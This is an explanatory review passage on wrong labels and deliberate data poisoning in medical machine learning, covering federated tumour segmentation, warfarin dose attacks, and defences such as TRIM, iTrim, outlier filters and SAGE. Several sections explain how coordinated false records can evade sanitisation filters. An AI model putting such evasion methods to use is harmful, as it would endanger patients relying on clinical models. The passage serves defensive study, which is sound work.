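A high score does not prove that the labels are good either. The competition's training data also contains blood wrongly marked as tumour, so a model may have learned this mistake, and its output will then match the wrong outline. In the FeTS study, a site that accepted the software's drafts without correcting them would probably have scored well, because the drafting models and the starting model were trained on versions of the same public collection.

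Local scores are therefore useful for deciding which cases to inspect, but a poor basis for expelling a hospital. Pati and colleagues, who read all the scores by hand, recommend automatic alerts that run on each site's own computers. Staff could then inspect the failed cases without sending them off site. This relies on the site being honest, because each site calculates its own score and could report a false one.

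### How far the robustness claim goes

Pati and colleagues conclude that federated learning "is robust to data quality issues" because the global score kept rising while Site 48 took part. They also cite an earlier study in which 20 neuroradiologists compared outlines for 100 new patients without knowing who or what had drawn them. On average, the neuroradiologists preferred a model's outlines to those of the technicians who had labelled its training data. A model can apparently average out some of the errors in its training labels.

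But the researchers never trained the model without Site 48, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how much better it would have been. The global score is also an insensitive measure here. More than doubling the number of patients had made no measurable difference on outside data, so 46 patients were unlikely to make one, whether their outlines were good or bad. And some other data faults in the study did harm the global model until the coordinators fixed them. The evidence supports only the claim that accidental errors at one small site among dozens did no visible damage to the average score.

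That depends heavily on how small the site's weight is. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, trained a model to outline lung disease at six German university hospitals and gave each hospital equal weight, whatever its size. One faulty hospital there would have a weight of about 17%, compared with 0.8% for Site 48. Three of the hospitals drew their outlines by hand and three corrected drafts from software, and the researchers link this inconsistency to poorer performance.

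Several sites making the same error are a bigger threat than several sites making different ones. Helland and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers shrank or enlarged brain tumour outlines. Models got worse as the distortion grew, but less so when shrunken and enlarged outlines were mixed, presumably because the errors partly cancelled out. If many hospitals misread the protocol in the same way, their errors would not cancel out.

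Rare conditions are another gap, because the global score would still look fine if the only hospital treating one had drawn its outlines wrongly.

The study also did not test deliberate falsification. Its sites trusted one another and confirmed identities through personal contact. Encrypted connections and protected hardware at the server guarded the updates and the averaging, but neither reveals whether a hospital drew its outlines honestly. An attacker can also choose errors that all push the model in the same direction, whereas accidental errors often don't.

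### A benchmark with real disagreement between experts

One faulty site can't show how much wrong outlines reduce accuracy in general. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, June 2026), which has the same lead author as the German study, measured this with six datasets, each divided among three to five simulated sites. In five of the datasets, several people had outlined the same images. The researchers used one person's outline, chosen at random, as the "noisy" label and a consensus of all the outlines as the "clean" one. In the sixth, software had drawn the noisy outlines and an expert the clean ones.

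The noise came in three types: disagreement about where the edge lies, structures that someone had missed or added, and structures with the wrong class, such as the wrong grade of prostate cancer. The researchers compared plain federated averaging with four methods designed for bad labels:

- FedA3I groups sites by whether they tend to draw outlines too large or too small, and adjusts their weights.
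- IOP-FL gives each site its own version of the model, combining local and shared training.
- FedCorr looks for noisy sites and replaces suspicious labels with the shared model's predictions.
- FedSelect chooses which samples to train on, based on how the model responds to them during training.

The table gives Dice scores multiplied by 100, all measured against clean outlines. "Noisy" means that every site trained on noisy labels.

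| Dataset | Types of noise | Plain averaging, clean | Plain averaging, noisy | Best method, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | Edges, missing or extra | 56.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 (IOP-FL) |
| Retinal photographs | Edges | 93.2 | 86.1 | 86.5 (IOP-FL) |
| Prostate tissue | All three | 32.1 | 30.6 | 35.0 (FedCorr) |
| Mouse tumour CT | Edges, missing or extra | 92.5 | 90.5 | 90.7 (FedSelect) |
| Tumour MRI | Edges, missing or extra | 81.2 | 74.8 | 77.6 (IOP-FL) |
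| Breast MRI | Edges, missing or extra | 68.3 | 63.1 | 69.3 (IOP-FL) |

With plain averaging, noisy labels throughout lowered scores by about 5 points on average. When half the labels at every site were noisy, the average drop was only 1 point, nearly all of it from the breast scans. When some sites had only noisy labels and the rest only clean ones, the average drop was 3 points. Concentrating the errors at particular sites may therefore be worse than spreading them out, but the comparison is imperfect because the share of noisy samples in the concentrated case ranged from 29% to 74%.

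The special methods recovered less than 1.1 points on three of the six datasets. On the breast scans, IOP-FL nearly eliminated the loss, scoring 69.3 with noisy labels and 69.8 with clean ones. FedCorr came out ahead on prostate tissue because it already suited that dataset better with clean labels, scoring 39.1, but it still lost 4 points to the noise.

No method performed best in every condition. FedSelect had the best average rank and was the most consistent at finding the right number of structures. Only IOP-FL had a statistically significant advantage over plain averaging in Dice score, by an average of 0.3 points across all datasets and noise conditions. FedA3I and FedCorr often did worse than plain averaging. On retinal photographs with clean labels, they scored 84.7 and 82.2, while plain averaging scored 93.2.

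These results may even overstate how well the special methods work, because the researchers chose each method's settings by its average validation score on the same six datasets. The noise was also fairly mild, mostly ordinary disagreement between people who had looked at the image, so the benchmark provides little evidence about outlines as wrong as some of those Zenk and colleagues found.

### Correcting labels where they are

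A label-correction method tries to repair a bad outline during training without anyone having to look at it. Hafezi Kafshgari, Hadizadeh and Saeedi (2026), in *SPLITFED-CL*, published one in May 2026. It uses a form of federated learning that splits the model itself, so that each site runs the first and last layers and the server does the heavy calculation in between. Each site trains a "student" model, and a "teacher" model is built from the average of all the students. Correction then works as follows:

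1. The student and the teacher both outline an image, and the software measures how far each prediction is from the label supplied by the site.
2. If both errors are at or below a threshold, the label counts as reliable. If both are above it, the label counts as unreliable. The published rule leaves out images on which the two models fall on different sides.
3. For an unreliable label, the software finds the areas where the student, the teacher and the label conflict. There it adopts the student's answer if the student is more than 90% confident, or else the teacher's if the teacher is. If neither is, the original label stays.
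4. The site trains on the reliable labels at full weight and on the corrected ones at a lower weight, which starts near zero and grows as the models improve.
5. The server averages the students, giving more weight to sites with many reliable labels and low errors on them.

The threshold starts so high that almost every label passes, since an untrained model is in no position to judge. The server then recalculates it each round as

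τ = Σᵢ qᵢ (μᵢ + λσᵢ)

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors at site i, and the weights qᵢ favour sites with low errors. The number λ falls from 3 to 0 over the first 50 of the 100 rounds, so the test becomes stricter.

Hafezi Kafshgari and colleagues tried the method on ultrasound images from childbirth, microscope images of embryos and photographs of skin lesions. They created most of the wrong outlines artificially by shifting edges where they were blurred, faint or sharply curved, as a tired person might. For one of the five simulated skin-lesion sites, they instead used 600 real outlines of lower quality, which people had made with a semi-automatic tool and a novice had checked.

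They measured overlap as the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either, which is stricter than the Dice score. It rose from 0.856 with plain averaging to 0.900 with the full method for embryos, and from 0.720 to 0.764 for skin lesions. Without label correction, the method reached 0.883 and 0.741, so label correction accounts for about 40% of the gain for embryos and about half for skin lesions.

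The skin-lesion result needs to be replicated. The score matches that of plain averaging with clean labels to four decimal places, and three other measures match exactly or differ by 0.0001. That is an odd coincidence for two separately trained models, and the tables give no margins of error.

The researchers corrupted 20%, 50%, 80% and 0% of the ultrasound labels at four sites, and the method flagged 18.8%, 45.6%, 74.8% and 0.4%. The close match is encouraging, especially at the clean site. But the study doesn't report how many of the flagged labels were actually wrong, so the method may have flagged some correct labels and missed corrupted ones.

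Two older label-correction methods in the same comparison, CELC and DHLC, did worse than plain averaging on all three datasets. A correction can replace a good label with a bad one, and this risk is greatest for the kinds of cases the shared model has learned least about. If a hospital correctly outlines a rare tumour that both models get wrong with high confidence, SplitFed-CL will mark the label as unreliable and replace part of it with the models' incorrect outline.

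## False records in clinical tables and in warfarin dosing

The FeTS study had no model trained without Site 48's data for comparison. Experiments on deliberate poisoning avoid this problem because the researchers add false records to a dataset they trust, then compare the resulting model with one trained on the original data.

Many of these experiments use tables in which each row is a patient and each column is a fact about that patient, such as age, a blood test result or a diagnosis. Tables are easier to falsify than images because a false row needs only plausible numbers. They are also harder to check, since a reviewer cannot re-examine a row of numbers the way a second radiologist can reread an X-ray.

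### An early study with five health datasets

*Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2015) tested how adding false records to five healthcare datasets affected six learning algorithms. Some records were meant to cause errors of any kind, and others to make the model favour a particular diagnosis. The same procedure worked across the algorithms.

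The attack also worked when the attacker had only summary statistics about the training data, and sometimes with no access to the data at all, though less well. Keeping patient records confidential therefore does not fully protect against poisoning, especially as medical papers routinely publish the averages and ranges of their data.

The study's defence tracks several accuracy measures and looks for deviations. A measure such as the share of cancers detected can reveal errors that barely change overall accuracy.

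Tracking a model's accuracy requires a sound model for comparison. A hospital that retrains its model every month has one if the false records arrive in the sixth month. If they were there from the start, accuracy has been low all along and there is no drop to notice. A developer who trains only once could instead leave out one site's data at a time and see whether the model improves. But an improvement wouldn't prove that the site's data were false, since its patients might differ from those at other sites.

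### Testing samples one at a time

A related defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each sample before adding it to the training set. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues introduced it in 2008 in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The software trains one small model with the new sample and one without it, compares their errors on held-out data, and rejects the sample if it increases the error too much.

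In the experiment, each small spam filter had 20 training emails and 50 held-out ones, about half of them legitimate. Over five random draws, every attack email lowered the average number of legitimate emails recognised by the filter by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam email lowered it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the attack emails without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam emails.

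Clinical records are a harder case for this method. Some of the attack emails contained an entire English dictionary, so each could affect how the filter classified almost any message. A false patient record has the same number of columns as a true one, and its effect on a model is usually small. The method would have to distinguish that effect from the random differences between genuine patients.

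The method also failed in the spam study when the attack emails were designed to block one particular future message. These emails did little harm to the filter's accuracy on the held-out emails, which did not include that message. False records about a rare disease could go undetected in the same way if no held-out patient has the disease.

### Why the held-out data must be clean

Both defences assume that a false record makes the model look worse on held-out data. If the held-out data also contain false records, a false record can make the model look better.

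Suppose a model predicts a drug dose, y, from one patient measurement, x. Four accurate records, written as (x, y), are (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), so the correct dose is always 2x. Adding the false record (2.5, 15) changes the best-fitting line from y = 2x to y = 2x + 2.

For a held-out patient with an accurate record, (5, 10), the original line correctly predicts a dose of 10, but the new line predicts 12, which reveals the damage. Now suppose the held-out data also include a false record, (2, 14). The original line misses that dose by 10 and the new line misses it by 8. The average squared error on the two held-out records is 50 for the original line and 34 for the new one, so the false training record seems to have improved the model, and the software accepts it.

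Developers usually create held-out data by setting aside a random part of the dataset, so some of the false records end up in each part. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, argue that a defender with only one dataset has to assume that the held-out data also contains false records. The alternative is a trusted set, a small collection of records whose labels and origin someone has independently checked. It also has to include the patients at risk. A random trusted set of 100 patients will contain, on average, one member of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

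### Predicting warfarin doses

Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. Too much can cause bleeding, and too little can allow clots. The right dose varies widely between patients, partly for genetic reasons. An international consortium has pooled records from many research centres to help predict the dose each patient needs.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, used the warfarin dataset to test poisoning of linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each fact about the patient by a weight and adding the results. The data covered 5,700 patients and included demographic details, other medicines, the reason for treatment and variants of two genes. The researchers kept only patients whose blood clotted at the rate doctors aim for, so that the recorded dose was a suitable value for the model to predict.

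They took 1,400 records and divided them equally into training, validation and test sets. They then added false records to the training set, in steps from 4% to 20%, and averaged the results over five runs. A computer search chose the false records that would do the most damage while keeping every value within the normal range of the data, so a simple range check would have passed them all.

The table shows how much the predicted doses changed when 20% of the records were false. Ridge and LASSO are common forms of linear regression that penalize large weights.

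| Share of patients | Minimum change in dose, ridge | Minimum change in dose, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.54% | 37.20% |
| 75% | 87.50% | 93.49% |
| 50% | 150.99% | 139.31% |
| 25% | 274.18% | 224.08% |
| 10% | 459.63% | 358.89% |

Jagielski and colleagues describe the LASSO result as an average change of 93.49% for 75% of patients. But their table gives 93.49% as a quantile, so three-quarters of patients had a change at least that large, and the average for those patients must be higher. An increase of 139.31% would raise a predicted dose of 30 mg a week, the median in the study, to about 72 mg.

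Smaller shares also did harm. With 8% false records, half the patients had their dose changed by about 75% or more.

These figures come from a simulation that favoured the attacker in several ways. A 20% share of false records is far more than most single sites contribute to a large consortium. (The study uses "20%" for both the share of all records and the ratio of false to honest ones, so the true share may have been nearer 17%.) The training set was also small. If the researchers divided the 1,400 records into thirds, it had fewer than 500 honest patients for a model with 167 inputs, which makes the model easy to distort. A doctor would also probably question a recommendation of more than twice the usual dose.

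The attacker in the main experiment also knew the training data, which is unlikely for someone at one hospital, but this knowledge mattered little. When the researchers designed the false records using a different sample of patients, the error on the warfarin data was 9% higher with LASSO and 30% higher with ridge than in the original attack.

### How TRIM removes records

A model's error on a training record is the difference between its prediction and the recorded value. Filters based on distance look for records that are far from the others, but TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues propose, looks for records that the model predicts badly. It needs no trusted set, but someone has to tell it how many records to keep. If a table has N records and the defender believes that n are honest, TRIM works as follows:

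1. Fit the model to all N records.
2. Calculate the model's error on every record and keep the n records with the smallest errors.
3. Fit the model again, using only those n records.
4. Return to step 2, considering all N records again, and stop when the error on the kept records no longer falls.

A record that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next. This matters because the false records have distorted the first model, so its errors don't reliably show which records are genuine. Some rules for combining sites' updates in federated learning are also based on trimming extreme values.

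Formally, TRIM looks for a set of records I and model parameters θ that together give the smallest loss:

minimise L(D_I, θ) over θ and I, where I contains exactly n of the N records

D_I denotes the records in the set I. L is the mean squared error, plus a penalty for large weights in methods such as ridge and LASSO.

The procedure always ends, because it stops unless a round lowers the loss, and there are finitely many ways to choose n records from N. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

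### Two false records, one of them harder to find

The earlier example is a best case for TRIM. The four honest records and the false record (2.5, 15) give the line y = 2x + 2, which misses each honest record by 2 and the false one by 8. Set to keep four records, TRIM drops the false one, fits the line again and gets y = 2x. The remaining errors are all zero, so it stops with the correct model.

Now replace the false record with (5, 2). Its dose is unremarkable, since an honest patient also has a dose of 2, but the line becomes y = 0.4x + 3.2:

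| Record | Predicted dose | Recorded dose | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| (2, 4) | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| (3, 6) | 4.4 | 6 | 1.6 |
| (4, 8) | 4.8 | 8 | 3.2 |
| (5, 2), false | 5.2 | 2 | 3.2 |

The false record and the honest record (4, 8) tie for the largest error, so the filter cannot distinguish them. The false record does more damage because it is at the end of the range of x, where a single point can tilt the line. The false record also reduces its own error by tilting the line towards itself.

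If TRIM happens to drop (5, 2), it recovers y = 2x. If it drops (4, 8) instead, the new line is roughly y = −0.06x + 3.66, which predicts slightly lower doses for patients who need higher ones. This line misses (4, 8) by about 4.6, its largest error on any record, so TRIM drops that correct record again and stops.

The four honest records are the better answer under TRIM's own objective, since their mean squared error is zero, while the four records TRIM kept have an error of about 2.74. With five records, a computer could try all five ways of dropping one. A real table has far too many combinations to try, and TRIM stops at a local minimum, an answer that its next step cannot improve.

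Even a perfect search could not establish that (5, 2) is false, because it could be an accurate record of a patient with a rare gene variant who needs an unusually low dose. Settling the question would require information from outside the table, such as the hospital's notes.

### What the guarantee covers

Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that false records can do. Suppose there are n honest records and αn false ones, with α less than 1. Let D be the honest records, θ* the model trained on them alone, and θ̂ the best possible solution to TRIM's objective on the poisoned table. Then there is a set D′ of at least (1 − α)n honest records for which

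MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) · L(D, θ*)

where MSE is the mean squared error. With 20 false records for every 100 honest ones, α is 0.2 and the factor is 1.25. So for at least 80 of every 100 honest records, the average squared error is at most 25% higher than the loss of the model trained on clean data.

The n honest records are one of the sets that TRIM could choose, so the best set must fit at least as well as they do. That set contains at most αn false records, so at least (1 − α)n of its records are honest. The total error of these honest records can't exceed that of the whole set, but averaging over fewer records can raise the mean error by a factor of up to 1/(1 − α), which equals 1 + α/(1 − α).

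The theorem holds for any design of the false records and any distribution of the honest data. This is a strength, because several earlier guarantees for robust regression relied on conditions that clinical data rarely meet. But the theorem assumes that the defender knows n, and it applies to the best possible solution, while TRIM may stop at a local minimum, as in the example with (5, 2).

The guarantee also excludes up to αn honest records, 20 of every 100 here, and does not limit the error for those patients, who could all belong to one group. If 5% of patients carry a gene variant that changes the dose they need, TRIM could discard all their records and the theorem would still hold.

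### How TRIM performed

In tests on warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, the median rise in mean squared error with the TRIM defence was 6.1% compared with models trained on clean data. One attack in five still raised the error by more than 27.2%. Without any defence, the strongest attack on the warfarin data multiplied the LASSO model's error by almost 20.

The worst results were well above the theoretical factor. With 12 false records for every 100 honest ones, the error reached 1.46 times the clean level, compared with 1.14 in the theorem. With 20, it reached 2.39 times the clean level on one dataset. These results don't contradict the proof, because the theorem is about training records and the tests used new ones. TRIM may also have stopped at local minima.

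An earlier version of the paper overstated TRIM's effectiveness because of a bug in the TRIM software. Jagielski and colleagues later found the bug and published corrected figures, including the 6.1%. TRIM still did much better than the other defences after the correction, but anyone comparing methods should check which version a quoted figure comes from.

Reject On Negative Impact, another of the defences, did poorly, as expected when each record has little effect. Its held-out data could also contain false records. Huber regression, a standard method that gives less weight to large errors, often did worse than no defence. The false records in this study resembled honest ones, so there were few obvious outliers for a method like this to resist.

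### When nobody knows how many records are false

In these experiments, TRIM received the true number of false records. A hospital consortium would not know that number, which might well be zero.

Müller and colleagues tested how TRIM performs when the defender wrongly guesses the share of false records. They made 4% of the records false in the same three kinds of data and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. When the guess was too low, false records stayed in the training set. Guesses that were too high removed genuine records, which also raised the error on new data.

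Their alternative, iTrim, estimates the share of false records. It runs TRIM with a series of guesses and measures the error on the training records kept each time. The error falls steeply while TRIM is still removing false records, then levels off once only genuine ones remain. iTrim uses the guess at which the error levels off. This avoids the usual method of choosing whichever setting works best on held-out data.

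The researchers tested the attack on the warfarin data under conditions closer to those of a real consortium. The dataset had 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the records on average. The researchers made 2% of the records false, which is about what one average contributor could do by falsifying everything it supplied. This attacker did not know what kind of model the consortium would train and had only a smaller, similar set of records to work from. The false records combined ordinary patient details with extreme doses.

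The table gives the average error in the predicted dose, apparently in milligrams a week. An "acceptable" dose is one within 20% of the correct dose.

| Model | Error, clean data | Error, 2% false | Error, 2% false with iTrim | Change in acceptable doses, 2% false without iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 | −22.3% |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 | −22.3% |
| Small neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 | −11.4% |
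| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 | +1.1% |
| Median of all seven models | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 | −21.1% |

So a single average-sized contributor could deny an acceptable dose to about a fifth of the patients who would otherwise have received one. This is more worrying than the much larger dose changes in the earlier study, because the attacker needs far less data and knowledge. The affected patients are also harder to notice, since an error of a few milligrams a week looks like ordinary prediction error.

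With the iTrim defence, the median change in acceptable doses in this test was zero. iTrim also did better than TRIM across 26 datasets when the defender overestimated the share of false records at 14%. A typical run took under two minutes.

Huber regression did nearly as well without this help, although it had failed badly in the study by Jagielski and colleagues, probably because the false records were of a different kind. An extreme dose for an ordinary patient produces a large error, and Huber regression gives large errors less weight. It has much less effect on a record like (5, 2), which pulls the line towards itself and so reduces its own error. A defence that does well against one set of false records may therefore fail against another, even on the same patients.

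iTrim has a similar weakness. It can find the point where the error levels off only if the false records have much larger errors than the honest ones. If the errors overlap, the curve has no clear bend, and the estimate could be too low or too high. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found that existing regression defences can fail against less conspicuous false records and sometimes leave a model less accurate than one with no defence.

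## What outlier filters and verified examples can remove

Unlike TRIM and iTrim, most outlier filters measure how far a record lies from other records, so they can run before anyone trains a clinical model. They also work on images once software has turned each image into a row of numbers.

### How the scores work

The software treats each record as a point, with one coordinate for each test result, and removes records whose score is above a cut-off. Four scores are common:

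- **Distance from the class average.** The class average is the average of all records with the same label. The score is the straight-line distance from it.
- **Distance along the line between class averages.** This counts only differences in the direction that separates one diagnosis from the other.
- **Distance to the nearest neighbours.** A record scores high if even the few records closest to it are far away.
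- **Distance from the main directions of variation.** Some test results usually rise and fall together, such as haemoglobin and the red blood cell count. The software finds the few combinations that explain most of the variation, then measures how poorly they describe each record. Low haemoglobin with a high red cell count would score high, although this pattern also occurs in thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder.

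Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, call the first two filters the sphere and the slab. A record x with label y stays in the training set if

sphere: ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

slab: |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_other⟩| ≤ s_y

where μ_y is the average for the record's own label, μ_other is the average for the other label, and r_y and s_y are the cut-offs. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

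### Five patients and two filters

Suppose a model has to recognise diabetes from two blood tests: fasting glucose, in mmol/L, and HbA1c, a percentage that reflects glucose levels over the past few months. Verified records from elsewhere average (5, 5) for people without diabetes and (9, 8) for people with it.

These averages are 5 units apart. A patient's distance along the line between them is 0.8 times the glucose difference plus 0.6 times the HbA1c difference, ignoring the sign of the total. This equals the slab score divided by 5, the distance between the averages. Both filters remove records with a distance above 3.

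| Patient | Label | Glucose | HbA1c | Distance from class average | Distance along the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No diabetes | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B, unit error | No diabetes | 90 | 5 | 85 | 68 |
| C, mislabelled | No diabetes | 8 | 7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| D | Diabetes | 10 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| E, rare but correct | Diabetes | 12 | 4 | 5.0 | 0 |

Patient B has a normal glucose of 5 mmol/L, but someone entered it in mg/dL, the unit common in the United States. Patients C and E both have diabetes. Patient E also has a disorder that destroys red blood cells early, which keeps HbA1c low even when glucose is high.

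The sphere removes B, C and E. E is further from the class average than C, the mislabelled record, so any cut-off that keeps E also keeps C. The slab removes B and C but keeps E, because E's unusual results are at right angles to the line between the averages. The slab is not always the better filter, though, because it would remove a correctly labelled patient with severe untreated diabetes (a glucose of 25 and an HbA1c of 14), whose distance along the line is 16.4.

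Both filters also depend on accurate averages. If the software calculates them from this table, the unit error raises the average glucose for "no diabetes" to 34.5. Patient A's correct record is then 29.0 from the class average and patient C's mislabelled record only 26.5, so the correct record looks more suspicious.

A range check should therefore come first. *Beyond the Model* (Subedar, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database of intensive-care records in which the highest recorded heart rate was 9,999,999 beats per minute. Keeping only heart rates between 1 and 600 removed just 507 of about 1.16 million measurements but reduced the standard deviation from 9,291.5 to 24.4. The upper limit is deliberately high because the heart can reach about 500 beats per minute during ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm disturbance.

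### A limit on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the harm from any set of false records that could pass a filter, instead of only testing the filter against particular attacks.

In their setting, an attacker adds up to ε false records for every honest one, so ε = 0.03 means three per hundred. The attacker knows the honest data, the filter and the training method. After filtering, the developer trains a model to minimise its loss, a penalty for answers that are wrong or only narrowly right. Then for any candidate model θ,

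average loss on honest records after the attack ≤ (1/n) · L(θ; D) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here D is the set of n honest records, L is the total loss on them and ℓ is the loss on a single record. The maximum is over every record (x, y) that the filter would accept, whether or not it exists.

Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the honest and false records together, so its total can't exceed θ's. Each false record adds no more to θ's total than the highest loss θ can have on a record the filter accepts. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the honest records alone can't exceed its total.

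Suppose a model θ has an average loss of 0.05 on the honest records and a loss of 1.5 on the worst acceptable record. With three false records per hundred, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.095. Under the study's loss function, a wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so the trained model would be wrong on at most 9.5% of the honest records. The software searches for the θ that gives the lowest limit.

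The limit is approximate because it depends on two assumptions. The dataset must be large enough for losses on new patients to resemble those in training, and the filter must not remove unpoisoned records that substantially affect the model. The second assumption is doubtful in medicine if the filter removes the records of patients like E.

As with TRIM's guarantee, all the errors could still fall on one small group of patients. The limit covers added records but not changes to existing ones. It also applies only to models whose loss is convex, meaning that training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. This excludes most neural networks. Calculating the limit requires the clean data, so it can be used to assess a filter during design but not to provide a guarantee for a model in use.

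The results varied between datasets. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filters the true class averages, which a real developer would not have. With 30 false records per hundred honest ones, the upper limits on the error rate were 7% for distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for distinguishing photographs of dogs from fish. No attack they tried raised the error rate above 4% on either task. But on IMDB film reviews, three false records per hundred raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though the filters still had the true averages. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to the task, which made it easier for false records to pass the filters. A health record with thousands of possible diagnosis and drug codes may be more like the reviews than the digits.

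Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, extended guarantees to neural networks without using a filter. Their software tracks the highest and lowest values that each parameter could reach if some of the data were false. In one test, they took a network that could already separate normal from abnormal retinal scans and trained it further on scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's as long as less than about 20% of the drusen scans in each training batch could be mislabelled. The guarantee is cautious because it covers the worst case for every parameter at once, which no real attack could achieve.

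### When false records move the filter

In practice, developers usually have to calculate the class averages from the same data the filter is supposed to clean. False records can then shift the averages, which also shifts the filter's limits. In the test with handwritten digits, Steinhardt and colleagues found that when the filter used averages from the contaminated data, 30 false records per hundred honest ones raised the error from 1% to 40%. With five or fewer false records per hundred, they could still certify the digits as safe.

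The upper limit on damage is also less informative when the filter depends on the false records. Each false record then changes which others can pass, so the software has to evaluate them all together and can only approximate the worst case. The limit may therefore be well above the damage that any attack could do. With a fixed filter, the software can evaluate one false record at a time, and with enough data it finds an attack that nearly reaches the limit, which shows that the limit is tight.

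Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters fitted to contaminated data. Four used the scores described above, and the fifth used the model's loss. The data contained three false records for every hundred honest ones, and each filter removed 5% of the records in each class, which was more than the total number of false records. The error still rose from 3% to 24% on emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews.

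These figures are closer to a worst case than to what an insider at one hospital could do. The attacker knew both the training data and the test data, and the study concentrated on the two text datasets because the image datasets had proved harder to attack.

The result shows why a filter can work well on accidental errors but fail against an attack. Unit errors and typing mistakes usually happen independently, so they tend to be scattered and far from other records. An attacker who designs false records as a group can keep each one within the normal range, while together they shift an average or give each other close neighbours. Systematic accidents can have a similar effect, as when a laboratory reports every result in the wrong unit for a month.

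A group of false records may still leave a pattern. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) studied an attack whose false samples lie unusually close together. Outlier filters usually flag samples that are too far from their neighbours, but they flagged those that were too close. This caught every false sample in two standard image collections without a false alarm. However, they designed the defence for one known attack, and on clinical data it might also flag repeated tests from a single patient.

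### Cleaning from a few verified examples

If its examples are verified correctly, a trusted set gives the software a reference that false records can't shift. Han, Atefi and colleagues (October 2026) describe a method in *SAGE* that needs very few verified examples, though some of them must be poisoned. It targets attacks that change an image slightly but keep its correct label. Rereading the diagnosis doesn't help against these attacks, because a second radiologist would agree with the label.

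SAGE works as follows:

1. The developer trains a neural network on a separate image collection, so that it turns images with the same label into similar rows of numbers.
2. Experts examine a few images from the suspect training set and mark each as clean (0) or poisoned (1).
3. The software compares every other training image with the verified ones and calculates a weighted average of their marks, in which similar images count for more.
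4. It removes every image with an average of 0.5 or more, and the developer trains the final model on the rest.

The weighted average for image i is

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ)

where gⱼ is the mark of verified image j, sᵢⱼ is its similarity to image i on a scale from −1 to 1, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The network never trains on the verified images, so it can't simply memorise them.

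In the main tests, the verified set had 22 images: two clean ones from each of ten classes, and two poisoned ones. Because clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by ten to one, an image must be clearly more similar to the poisoned pair before the software removes it. If its similarity is the same within each group, the gap must be at least ln(10)/τ. That is about 0.18 with a τ of 13, one of the values in the paper. (Another table gives 3.5 for what seems to be the same setting, which would require a gap of about 0.65.)

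Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 50,000 everyday photographs, 500 of them poisoned to make the model misclassify one chosen image. SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 over 20 trials under every attack setting. It reduced the attacks' success rate from between 15% and 100% of trials to at most 5%. It removed 1.5% to 2% of the training images, and between 35% and 51% of those were clean. Another defence, EPIC, also reduced one attack's success rate to 5%, but it removed about 20,000 images, compared with about 900 for SAGE.

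SAGE's other results were weaker. On a collection with 200 classes, it found only about half of the poisoned images, though the attack then succeeded in two of 20 trials instead of six. Against four backdoor attacks, it lowered the success rate from at least 90% to between 13% and 46%, which would still be dangerous in a clinic.

The method assumes that the experts' marks are correct and that the poisoned images they find resemble the ones they miss. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would probably make them less effective. Han and colleagues did not test this, or what happens if an expert marks a poisoned image as clean. They also did not test medical images, and they warn that SAGE may do worse on them because its network was trained on everyday photographs.

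### What a trusted set costs

The number of verified examples matters because each one takes an expert time to check. According to Han and colleagues, other methods that use a trusted set need 100 or 1,000 clean images, and one needs 20% of the training data (10,000 of the 50,000 photographs).

The time needed to verify a medical image varies widely, but five minutes is a reasonable figure for illustration. At that rate, verifying 22 images would take less than two hours, 1,000 about 83 hours and 10,000 about 833 hours. A second reader would double these times.

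The figure for 22 images doesn't include the search for the two poisoned ones. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert who recognised every poisoned image would have to examine about 200 on average to find two. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were unchanged. At that rate, an expert would have to examine more than 1,400 images to find two, which would take about 120 hours. Probably no hospital today has any known poisoned examples, and a hospital can't use SAGE until it finds some.

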